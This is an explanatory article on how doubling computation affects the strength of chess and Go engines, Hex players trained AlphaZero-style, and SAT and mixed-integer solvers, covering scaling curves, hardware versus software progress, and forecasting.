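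The best test of the claim is a set of matches in *Useful data*, each of 71,680 games, between Stockfish 17, from 2024, and Stockfish 14, from 2021. Stockfish 17's time was fixed at either 10 or 60 seconds per game, plus a little for each move, while Stockfish 14 had up to eight times as much. We can calculate how much extra time helped Stockfish 14 by subtracting one match result from another.

| Increase in Stockfish 14's time | Gain per doubling, balanced openings | Gain per doubling, unbalanced openings |
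|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds | 49 | 62 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 59 |
| 60 to 240 seconds | 26 | 38 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 42 |

From balanced openings, the last doubling added only 12 points. The engines played each opening twice, with colours reversed, and 92% of these pairs ended level at the longest time. Blass is close to right for games at least this long from balanced openings. A tournament game lasts longer and runs on a much larger computer, so the gain there is probably smaller.

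In the unbalanced openings, where one side starts with a clear advantage, the same doubling was worth 42 points. A small difference in skill can decide whether that side wins. These openings also have a ceiling. When both versions had 60 seconds, Stockfish 17 won one game and drew the other in 81% of the pairs. An engine that did this in every pair would score 75%, equivalent to a lead of 191 Elo points, so a lead of 164 has little room to grow. That may be why the gain in the last column appears to rise slightly at the end.

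The Stockfish project has another measure that largely removes the effect of the openings. It leaves out pairs of games that end level and compares how many pairs each engine won, counting a pair double if the engine won both games. On this measure, which has its own units, the last doubling was worth 53 points from balanced openings and 48 from unbalanced ones. The doublings between 10 and 40 seconds were worth 66 from balanced openings and 73 from unbalanced ones. So the advantage from extra time shrinks by about a fifth from balanced openings and a third from unbalanced ones, while the ordinary Elo gain from balanced openings shrinks by three quarters.

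Stockfish 18 is unlikely to be very different, because the Computer Chess Index rates it at most 29 points above its predecessor at any time limit. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Blass's. A faster computer still makes a top engine play better, but the improvement seldom changes the result of long games from ordinary openings.

Blass also invented a game in which faster computers would be useless. Two engines play twenty moves of chess, and the winner depends on whether the number of possible continuations from the final position is odd or even. If counting them takes 24 hours, an engine with two hours plays no better than an engine with one. The rules and the result are well defined, but a partial search does not show who is ahead. Extra search helps only if the engine's estimates become more reliable as it looks further ahead.

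### How much of the progress came from hardware?

Paul Christiano wrote *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* to encourage controlled tests of this. He distinguished between better software, bigger computers, and software that makes better use of bigger computers. Programmers design an engine for the machines of its time, so a new engine has its largest advantage on new hardware. He therefore proposed having an old and a new engine play at the computer speeds of both periods and measuring how much computation each needs to match the other.

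Hippke tried one half of this in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. A version of Rebel, a leading engine of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure. Hippke then compared two engines closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older engine needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the newer one. Good home computers had become about eight times faster over the same period, and an eightfold increase in computation added 189 points to Stockfish 3's rating.

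Hardware's share of the progress depends on how the total is measured. The two versions are 379 points apart on a rating list with many different engines, so hardware would account for 50%. They are 631 points apart in the Stockfish project's own tests, in which versions of Stockfish play each other, and hardware's share would be 30%.

These figures do not fit together well. An eightfold increase is three doublings, worth 63 points each, and a 32-fold increase is five. If later doublings add no more than earlier ones, five doublings add at most 315 points, which is less than either total. Measured against that maximum, the eightfold increase would account for at least 60% of the gap. Hippke's games lasted at most about 30 seconds, and matches often had only about 100 games, so hardware's share could easily be anywhere from a third to somewhat over half. Grace's estimate of about half, from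 four decades of progress, is in the middle of this range.

The share also depends on how long the games are. The Stockfish project calculates that version 14 needs about six times as much time as version 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about sixteen times as much in one-minute games. The sixteen is extrapolated, since version 17 was still ahead when version 14 had eight times as much time. The announcement of version 17 uses the more cautious figure of six. The ratio grows because each doubling of time adds less strength in longer games, so it takes more doublings to make up for the same improvement in software.

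Rating histories cannot replace such tests, because hardware and software often change together. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best rating on the Swedish list rose at a fairly steady rate from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. That year, the testers moved some programs to a much faster computer, and a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average program gained 120 points, but the rise in the top rating came from both changes.

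### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for some level of performance but nobody has the software to reach it. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates its size in chess by running Stockfish 8 at the speeds of older machines. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a home computer chip from 1994, Stockfish 8 played at a rating of about 2,850, Kasparov's level. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat him. At its largest, the overhang was a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation, or about ten years of hardware progress.

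Someone who forecasts from hardware alone would miss this potential, and performance could jump as soon as better software appeared. Better software can also make up for slower hardware. Regan reports a match in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

The chess estimate may be somewhat too high. Hippke gave the slowed-down engine as much memory as usual, which a 1994 computer might not have had. Programmers also tune modern engines with enormous numbers of test games, so some of the knowledge in the software took later hardware to produce. For this reason, Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge or at least measure its influence. The overhang also shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can do much. Engines that depend on large neural networks lose more strength on old processors than Stockfish 8 does.

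### A forecast over ten doublings

According to the curve that Laskos fitted to the Houdini results, ten more doublings from 8 million nodes per move, a 1,024-fold increase in speed, would add about 460 points. The first of these doublings would add 64 points, the second 59 and the tenth 33. If the gain instead stayed constant at its level at 8 million nodes per move, about 70 points per doubling, the total would be 700.

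Komodo's sixth doubling added 73 points, so a forecaster could have made the same prediction at that point. But the next two doublings added 59 and 51 points, and by Ajedrecista's curve the following eight together would add less than 80 more. The total gain from all ten would be about 190 points, little more than a quarter of the forecast.

Someone who had used the rule earlier would have made the opposite mistake.

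| Ten doublings | Forecast at 70 points each | Gain on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini, 16,000 to 16 million nodes (measured) | 700 | 1,246 |
| Houdini, 16 million to 17 billion nodes (fitted) | 700 | about 460 |
| Komodo after its sixth doubling (two measured, eight fitted) | 700 | about 190 |

An engine that gains 700 points has an expected score of 98% against the original engine, compared with 93% for a gain of 460 and 75% for a gain of 190. The two lower figures come from curves extended well beyond the data, and the difference between them is a fair indication of how uncertain such a forecast is. They also leave out software improvements. From 2021 to 2024, new software strengthened Stockfish in one-minute games about as much as four doublings of speed.

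## Go and Hex: search combined with trained networks

Search works well in chess partly because a crude evaluation function, little more than a count of the pieces, is a fair guide to who is winning. In Go, players take turns placing identical stones on a board with 361 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. No stone has a fixed value, and a group's survival may depend on a fight fifty moves away. Programmers never found a formula that judged Go positions well, so the deep search that made chess programs strong did little for Go.

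### Monte Carlo tree search

The method that changed this, from 2006 onwards, evaluates a position using playouts. In a playout, the program finishes the game very quickly from that position, choosing moves at random or by simple rules, and records who wins. One playout provides almost no evidence, but a thousand give a usable estimate.

Monte Carlo tree search uses the playouts to grow a tree of moves, one position at a time. In each round, the program starts from the position on the board and follows moves already in the tree, preferring those that have won often or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position to the tree and plays the game out from there. It then updates the number of visits and the share of wins for every move on the path to that position. After thousands of rounds, it plays the move with the most visits.

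Suppose one move has won 60 of its 100 playouts and another has won 2 of its 5. The first looks better, but five playouts are weak evidence, so the program tries the second move a few more times. If the second move keeps losing, the program gives nearly all further playouts to the first. The tree therefore grows deepest where the play looks promising.

Such a search has no fixed depth, so the formula that converts points per ply into points per doubling does not apply directly. A computer twice as fast runs twice as many playouts, which makes the estimates more reliable and extends parts of the tree. Each doubling will not necessarily add the same number of points.

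### Doubling the playouts

Grace describes two scaling studies from this period. In 2011 Baudiš and Gailly varied the number of playouts per move in their program Pachi and measured its rating against a different Go program. Each doubling of playouts raised the rating less than the one before. Spreading the work over a cluster of computers without fast shared memory gave even smaller gains.

A 2008 study by Dailey compared MoGo, one of the best programs of its time, with a much weaker one called FatMan. The two were about equally strong when MoGo used 64 playouts per move and FatMan used 1,024, so MoGo's better software was worth about four doublings of playouts. From there, both programs gained roughly 100 points per doubling, though the gain again shrank as the doublings continued. Grace estimates that a sixfold increase in speed added about 260 points in the middle of the range, also about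 100 per doubling, and considerably less beyond that.

These results closely resemble the early ones for chess. Thompson's Belle gained between 88 and 100 rating points per doubling, and later chess programs gained less as they searched further. Draws explain part of the decline in chess but cannot explain the decline in Go, because White normally receives seven and a half points for moving second, and the half point rules out a tie.

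### What the networks added to AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined this search with neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, which training changes until the outputs fit a set of examples. AlphaGo's policy network assigned a probability to each possible move and so steered the search towards plausible ones. Its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the program averaged this estimate with the result of a playout. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

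Silver (2016) reports how strong the program was with various parts removed, at five seconds per move on a machine with 48 processors. It was rated 1,457 without its two networks and 2,890 with them. At 100 points per doubling of speed, plain search would have needed more than fourteen doublings to make up the difference, or a computer about 20,000 times as fast. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain search because the networks also used eight GPUs, the graphics chips on which most neural networks run, but eight GPUs would not make the machine 20,000 times as fast.

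Silver also measured how additional hardware affected AlphaGo's rating at two seconds per move. Five successive doublings of the number of search threads, from 1 to 32, added 190, 171, 101, 113 and 89 points. Doubling the number of GPUs from one to eight added 557, then 112, then 40 points. The 557-point gain is little evidence about Go itself, because forty threads had been waiting for a single GPU and the second GPU removed that bottleneck. After that, other parts of the machine limited the program. From 8 GPUs to 280, with processors increased in about the same proportion, the rating rose by 278 points, or 54 per doubling. That is within the range of the chess rule, although the gains from step to step were very uneven.

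Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, uses these figures to argue that much of AlphaGo's apparent leap came from hardware. The weakest configuration, with one GPU, was rated 2,181 and the strongest 3,168, which is the difference between a human amateur and a professional. Brundage considers the weakest configuration only slightly better than the leading rival programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. But it was rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, despite having two seconds per move to Crazy Stone's five, and a program with that lead wins about four games in five. Brundage is right that the largest machines made the advance look bigger than it was, but the networks had produced a clear lead without them.

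### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's networks first learned from records of human games. In 2017 DeepMind replaced them with a single network that learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero. Its network produces both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. When the search reaches a new position, the program evaluates it with the network's estimate alone, without a random playout.

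At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the average estimate for the move so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, N is the number of visits it has had, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Take c = 1.5 and a position with 100 visits. A move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.55 + 0.12 = 0.67. A move with Q = 0.40, P = 0.3 and only 9 visits scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the search tries the second move next. If its average stays at 0.40, its score will have dropped to about 0.55 by the time it has 30 visits, and the search will return to the first.

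The search also produces the training data. The network starts with random constants, and the program plays games against itself with 1,600 rounds of search per move. Because the search looks ahead, its visit counts are usually a better guide to the right move than the network's initial probabilities. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit counts and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn produces better training data. A new version of the network is used to generate games only if it wins more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current one, a lead of about 35 Elo points.

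After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for forty days and rated all the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
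| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. The smaller network ran 1,600 rounds of search in 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds allows about 20,000 rounds, a little over fourteen doublings from a single evaluation of the position. That gives an average of about 150 points per doubling. The larger network was probably slower, which would make the average slightly higher.

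The comparison with the version that beat Lee Sedol is more important for forecasting. That version used 48 of Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Zero used four. At 100 points per doubling, a twelvefold cut in hardware should have lowered the rating by about 360 points, but AlphaGo Zero's rating was 1,446 points higher. Some of the gain came from the network's design. In a separate test on identical training data, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

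These ratings may be too high at the top, because most of them come from games between closely related programs. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, and say that the ratings would otherwise be unrealistically high. However, AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master in the table is close to the 363 points implied by its 89–11 win in games with two hours per player.

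Before AlphaGo, the highest-rated Go program in DeepMind's tournament was Crazy Stone, at 1,929. Even if each doubling of computer speed had kept adding 100 points, Crazy Stone would have needed about 33 doublings, or a computer some six billion times as fast, to reach AlphaGo Zero's rating. The scaling studies had measured one method correctly, but they contained no information about a different method with a much higher curve. Fitting a line to the history of Go ratings and computing power has the same problem, because gains from a change of method look like gains from more computing power.

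Extrapolating the ratings over time worked better. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go ratings and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was only a year too early, while Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, thought it was another decade away. A trend over time includes the effects of new ideas and larger teams as well as faster computers, so extrapolating it can give the right date even if no one knows how much a doubling of computer speed improves play. One success out of a handful of forecasts is weak evidence, though, and Brundage notes that progress slowed between the forecast and the last few months before AlphaGo.

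### Hex on boards of different sizes

AlphaGo Zero was too expensive to repeat hundreds of times with different amounts of training, so Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used a much smaller game, Hex. Two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules stay the same on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the game as well as the amount of computation.

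He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using a version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and other games. He saved copies at intervals, which gave him 2,800 players, and rated them from 1,024 games between each pair on the same board size. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so he could set perfect play to a rating of zero. The best networks scored about evenly against MoHex. All players searched 64 nodes per move, so only training compute varied.

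For each board, Jones took the highest rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training. The result is a flat stretch at the level of random play, then a straight climb, then a second flat stretch at perfect play. On the climb, the fitted curve is

rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training and n is the length of the board's side. The lower flat stretch is at 570 − 270 × n. From these coefficients one can work out where the climb ends and how long it is.

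| Board | Rating of random play | Operations needed for perfect play | Doublings from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.6 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 7 × 10^12 | 5 |
| 7×7 | −1,320 | 3 × 10^14 | 9 |
| 9×9 | −1,860 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 12 |

Jones writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each step in board size, but this must be a mistake. The six steps from the smallest board to the largest would add 3,000 points, and he gives the whole gap on the largest board as about 2,000.

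Returns are logarithmic throughout the climb. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 points, or 150 per doubling, more than twice the chess rule. When Jones checked the ratings by playing every network against a single strong opponent, the results were noisier and the slope was 600 points per tenfold increase, or about 180 per doubling. But the constant gain depends on choosing the best network at each level of training. Any one network improves along an S-shaped curve and then stops, so sustaining the gain requires moving to larger networks.

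Forecasting worked unusually well here. A curve fitted only to the small boards predicted the results on larger boards, and the error shrank rapidly as Jones included more board sizes. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours, so this kind of forecast also takes little compute. However, the forecast covers only one method on one family of games and, like the Go studies, would not have predicted the arrival of a better method.

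### Why should the returns be logarithmic?

In chess, the usual explanation for logarithmic returns is the exponential growth of the game tree. Jones mentions a different mechanism, suggested to him by Paul Christiano, that doesn't involve a tree. In Christiano's example, each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and whoever has the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's computation draws two thirds of all the numbers, and so wins two thirds of the time. Each doubling adds 120 Elo points, no matter how many doublings came before.

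Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the general form. If the odds of winning grow as a power α of the ratio of computation, then

gain per doubling = 400 × log10(2) × α ≈ 120 × α

The game with random numbers has α = 1. The chess rule of fifty to seventy points corresponds to an α between about 0.4 and 0.6. For Hex, Neumann and Gros point out that Jones's own slope implies an α of about 1.3, which means that a player with twice the computation wins 70% of games. Jones had written that such a player wins about two thirds, which would match the game with random numbers exactly. The match is only approximate, and Jones himself thought that it might be a coincidence.

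Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five on a board whose quarters rotate. A player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, yet α for training compute was 0.55 in both games. Each doubling of training compute therefore added 66 Elo points, until the players came close to perfect play.

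This figure is near the upper end of the chess range, but the match is weak evidence that the same rule holds here, because the chess rule is about inference compute and this figure is about training compute. The same kind of program also gained more than twice as much in Hex, and Neumann and Gros cannot say whether the difference comes from the games or the network designs. They also expect the exact values to change with better-tuned training. The gain stayed the same in a game tree with forty times as many branches, which suggests that, for training at least, the shape of the tree matters less than it does in a chess engine.

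In the experiments, each time training compute doubled, the best network size grew by a factor of about 1.5, and the rest of the increase went into longer training. If the same law applies to Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had networks up to a hundred times too small for the amount of training they received. Neumann and Gros consider this uncertain because those games are much larger and DeepMind used a different type of network.

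Larger networks do not always help. A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), found that ratings in checkers and in the African board game Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Other Oware players trained with different settings became stronger, so these players had not reached perfect play. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in the training games. The largest networks got better at those positions but worse at the earlier ones that usually decide the game. A forecaster who had seen only the rising part of the curve would have had no warning of the fall.

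### Exchanging training for search

More training and more search during the game can both make a player stronger, and Jones measured how much of one could replace the other. He let networks trained on the 9×9 board search between 1 and 512 nodes per move. For any given level of play, ten times as much training made up for about fifteen times less search, until the search reached its minimum of one node.

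In Hex, ten times the training is worth about 500 points. If fifteen times the search, or 3.9 doublings, is worth the same, each doubling of search adds roughly 130 points. As with training, the gain per doubling varies, and each network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a formula that lets a curve bend from one slope to another accurately predicts the later part of one of these curves from the earlier part.

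Even when the exchange rate is near one to one, training and search can differ in the total computation they require, because training happens once and search happens at every move. Suppose a developer increases the training of a 9×9 Hex network from 10^15 to 10^16 operations and in return cuts the search from 64 nodes to about 4. By Jones's figures, a network good enough for perfect play needs about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so the smaller search saves about 30 million operations per move. The savings match the extra training after about 300 million moves, or several million games. For only a few thousand games, more search would take less computation overall than more training.

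Jones was surprised that training and search computation were so easy to exchange, since he had thought of search computation as much less valuable. His explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might occur.

When time or computation per move is limited, a larger network examines fewer positions because it takes longer to evaluate each one. Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four players the same inference compute and found that rating rose with network size up to a point. Beyond that, the trend stopped holding because the largest networks could do too little search. With more computation per move, the trend continued to larger network sizes.

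### Self-play chess in 2026

Braun brought this method back to chess on a small budget in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026). He trained a network from random constants for two and a half days on one computer with eight ordinary GPUs, which cost about $43 to rent. He then played it against Stockfish 13, using several limits on how many nodes Stockfish could examine. The last column below counts a move chosen without search as one look at the position.

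| Searches per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The last tenfold increase added 137 points, compared with 469 for the increase from 100 to 1,000. Each rating comes from a match of 100 games and has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the final gain could be about 20 to 60 points per doubling. In the longest searches, Braun also let the program examine up to sixteen positions at once, which saves time but makes each search slightly less effective.

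The drop from 141 to 57 may be less sudden than it looks, because the ratings in the table come from games against Stockfish at different node limits. In two cases, Braun tested the program at neighbouring search budgets against the same opponent. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 searches added 43 points per doubling against Stockfish with 50,000 nodes. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 40 per doubling against Stockfish with 100,000 nodes. By this measure, the gain hardly changed over the last two steps, and most of the decline came earlier. Without draws, the two gains were 78 and 73 points per doubling.

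Braun's matches also show that the gain per doubling can depend on the program as well as the game. His program was about as strong with 10,000 searches as Stockfish 13 was with 100,000 nodes, and about as strong with 100,000 searches as Stockfish was with 200,000 nodes. His program therefore needed a tenfold increase in search, or a little over three doublings, to improve as much as Stockfish did from one doubling, which was worth about 130 points on the same scale. Houdini gained about as much as Stockfish from a doubling at similar numbers of nodes.

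The likely reason is that the trained network already supplies much of what a small search would find. Without any search, Braun's program played almost as well as Stockfish searching 1,000 nodes. With 100 searches, it kept pace with Stockfish at 10,000 nodes, a ratio of a hundred to one. By 100,000 searches, the ratio had fallen to two to one. These ratios compare numbers of positions rather than time, and a neural network takes far longer than Stockfish to evaluate each position.

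### Playing without search

Without search, Braun's network lost about 1,600 rating points and AlphaGo Zero's lost 2,130. But a better network can replace a lot of search in an older program. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, evaluating the position once per move, came within 90 points of the version of AlphaGo that used 176 GPUs to beat Fan Hui. That earlier AlphaGo's policy network rated only 1,517 by itself. Silver reports that this policy network won just 8% of its games against Crazy Stone, although Brundage claims that it outperformed all existing search programs.

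A network that plays without search may still get its strength from searches run during training. AlphaGo Zero and Braun's program learned their move probabilities from the visit counts of millions of searches. Braun estimates that his training run used about 100 billion rounds of search, or some 500 for each of 209 million positions. The network's size limited how much it could retain from these searches.

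Braun tested how large the network needs to be by training small networks to imitate the results of the large one. A student about thirteen times smaller trailed its teacher by 291 points when both had 64 searches per move. It matched the teacher when it had 850 searches, about thirteen times as many, which made the total arithmetic of the two networks equal. In practice, the student could not run 850 searches in the time its teacher needed for 64, because the rest of the program did not become thirteen times faster. It completed only 186 in that time and still trailed by 166 points.

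At larger search budgets, extra search was a much poorer substitute for network size. Another student of about the same size, a thirteenth that of the full network, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the full network reached 2,925 with 1,000. Longer training of the same network would not have helped much either. When Braun continued the main run, the rating levelled off, and he expects further training to add tens of points rather than hundreds.

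DeepMind went further in this direction in 2024, when Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network to play without search. It was a Transformer, the type used in language models, and it learned from annotated human games instead of from self-play. Neumann and Gros describe one of the team's experiments, which varied how often each position appeared in training. The network solved chess puzzles much better if it saw all positions equally often than if it saw them as often as they occur in human games, where a few opening positions are very common. A program with search can analyze an unfamiliar position during a game, but a network without search relies on what it learned in training. Its strength therefore depends on which positions the training covered, which training compute does not measure.

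## Logic and scheduling solvers: search without an opponent

Solvers are programs that search a tree of options for the answer to a fixed problem, such as whether a circuit design contains an error or which crew should fly which plane. The search is as well defined as in chess, but a solver has no opponent and therefore no Elo rating, so researchers count how many problems it solves.

### How solvers search

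Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the question of whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a dinner host has four conditions: if Ann comes, Bob comes; if Ann comes, Carl comes; Bob and Carl cannot both come; and either Ann or Dora must come. These can all hold, for example if only Dora comes.

A SAT solver branches by guessing one value, say that Ann comes. It then propagates the guess by working out what must follow. Bob and Carl both have to come, which breaks the third condition. The solver traces this conflict back to its cause and adds a new condition, that Ann does not come. In a larger problem, the solver might have made guesses for twenty other guests before it reached Ann. Plain backtracking could run into the same conflict for each of the million or so combinations of those guesses, but the learned condition prevents the conflict in all of them.

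Mixed-integer programming looks for the best plan when some quantities have to be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. Suppose a lorry can carry 10 tonnes, and there are three crates, weighing 6, 5 and 4 tonnes and worth 12, 8 and 6. The solver first allows crates to be split, which makes the problem much easier. The best load is then the first crate and four fifths of the second, worth 18.4, so no load of whole crates can be worth more. Next it branches on whether to take the second crate. Without it, the first and third crates fill the lorry and are worth 18. With it, there is room for only five sixths of the first crate, and the total is again 18. The second branch cannot beat the first, so the solver skips the rest of it, much as alpha-beta pruning skips moves in chess.

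Solvers also add cuts, which are constraints that exclude split crates without excluding any real load. The first two crates together weigh 11 tonnes, so the solver can add the constraint that the lorry takes at most one of them. With this cut, the easy version of the problem gives the right answer without branching.

### What a doubling of speed adds

If each additional guest doubled the solving time, a computer twice as fast could handle a dinner with one more guest in the same time. Going from 60 guests to 100 would require forty doublings in speed, or a computer about a trillion times as fast.

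Real problems are less regular. Grace found that the best solving times in the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2011 ranged over about six orders of magnitude. The choice of solver also matters a great deal. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) recalls a test in which three leading commercial solvers were about equally fast on average but differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on individual problems.

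Average solving time is therefore a poor measure, and the number of problems solved within a time limit is more useful. Doubling the limit is equivalent to doubling the speed, so one long run shows how many more problems are solved with each doubling.

The size of the gain depends on how widely the problems vary in difficulty. If solving times were spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, or about twenty doublings, each doubling would add 5% of the problems, which is about 35 log-odds points in the middle of the range. If instead the odds of solving a problem grow as a power of the time allowed, every doubling adds the same number of log-odds points, as in the formula that Neumann and Gros use for games, although here that number depends on the mix of problems in the test.

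### A curve from 2025

In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) tested versions 9 and 10 of SCIP, a free solver for mixed-integer problems. They ran each version on 349 problems with three random seeds and a limit of 5,400 seconds, and kept 1,046 runs. They sorted the results by the slower version's time, so we can calculate how many runs both versions finished within a given time. Version 10 is only 2% faster on average, so combining the two should not distort the curve much.

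| Time allowed | Runs solved by both versions | Gain per doubling since the row above | The same with 1,046 unsolvable runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 (3%) | | |
| 10 seconds | 104 (10%) | 71 | 69 |
| 100 seconds | 346 (33%) | 78 | 70 |
| 1,000 seconds | 691 (66%) | 72 | 48 |
| 5,400 seconds | 855 (82%) | 59 | 24 |

For example, the odds of success rise from 346/700 at 100 seconds to 691/355 at 1,000 seconds, a factor of 3.9, which equals 238 log-odds points. A tenfold increase in time is 3.32 doublings, so each doubling adds 72 points.

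SCIP follows the fifty-to-seventy rule better than modern chess engines do. Its gain per doubling stays between 59 and 78 points over more than twelve doublings, while Houdini's fell by more than three quarters over thirteen.

However, Hojny and colleagues included only problems that earlier versions of SCIP had solved. The last column of the table shows the result if the test also contained an equal number of problems that SCIP could never solve. The solver and its solving times are the same, but the gain now falls by about two thirds, much as in chess. The shape of such a curve is therefore reliable only if nobody has filtered the problems by difficulty, but organisers usually filter them. According to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*, the organisers of a contest for a close relative of SAT recently limited the number of easy problems because solvers had finished many of the previous year's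 problems very quickly.

### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared old solvers on a 2019 computer with new solvers on a 1999 computer, which had a Pentium III processor. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. They also ran each solver on the other computer to show how the change of hardware affected it.

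| Solver | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer | Gain in log-odds points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 11 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 97 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 233 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 457 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 | 518 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 718 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. If we count every problem that at least one solver in a group finished, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have been at least as important as better hardware.

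They do not measure how much faster the new computer was. Koch and colleagues found a factor of about 20 between a somewhat faster Pentium III and a recent desktop computer, so the difference here was probably between four and five doublings. Each doubling then added about 2 points for Grasp and about 160 for MapleSat19. The second figure is sensitive to small changes in the results, because MapleSat19 left only five problems unsolved on the new computer. If it had failed on ten, its total gain would have been about 590 points instead of 718, still far more than Grasp's.

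It also prevents us from dividing the progress neatly between hardware and software. If we start with Grasp on the old computer and change the hardware first, the new computer adds 3 solved problems and the new software then adds 119. If we change the software first, MapleSat19 adds 4 and the new computer then adds 118. This is an extreme case of the problem Christiano raised for chess, that programmers design software for the machines of its time. Fichte and colleagues aren't sure why MapleSat19 does poorly on the old computer, but they suspect its data structures and tuning suit modern hardware.

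Learning from conflicts seems to be part of what lets a solver benefit from speed. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style to represent different periods. The one that only branches and propagates solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. The one that also learns from conflicts went from 31 to 98. Learning is not the only way to benefit, though, because the solver without it went from 4 to 45 when a separate program simplified the problems first.

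### More processors

Recent computers have gained more from additional processors than from faster ones. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best single-processor solver solved 327 of 400 problems, given 5,000 seconds per problem. The best parallel solver, running 64 threads, solved 337 given 1,000 seconds per problem. If every thread did a full processor's work, the parallel solver used about thirteen times as much computation, and each doubling of computation added only about 8 log-odds points. This figure is rough because the two solvers were different programs running on different machines.

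The 2026 results allow a better comparison because the same solver, Mallob, ran at two sizes. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group that develops Mallob, reports that it solved 300 problems with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds per problem, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. Using 25 times as many cores therefore helped about as much as making each core five times as fast, assuming the two machines' cores were equally fast. At that rate, doubling the number of cores is worth half a doubling of speed, compared with two thirds in chess folklore.

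### Twenty years of mixed-integer programming

Koch and colleagues ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer, and compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one on each problem. The old solvers solved 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems within 24 hours, and on these the new solvers were about 50 times faster. Hardware also became about 20 times faster, for a total speed-up of 1,000 times. For linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement, better algorithms made solvers only nine times faster.

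Measured in doublings, faster hardware accounts for 43% of the total speedup on mixed-integer problems, close to the estimate of about half for chess. But this leaves out the problems that the old solvers could not finish. If we count each of those as taking exactly the time limit, better software makes solvers 37 times faster on the newest set of problems with a one-hour limit, and 335 times faster with a 24-hour limit.

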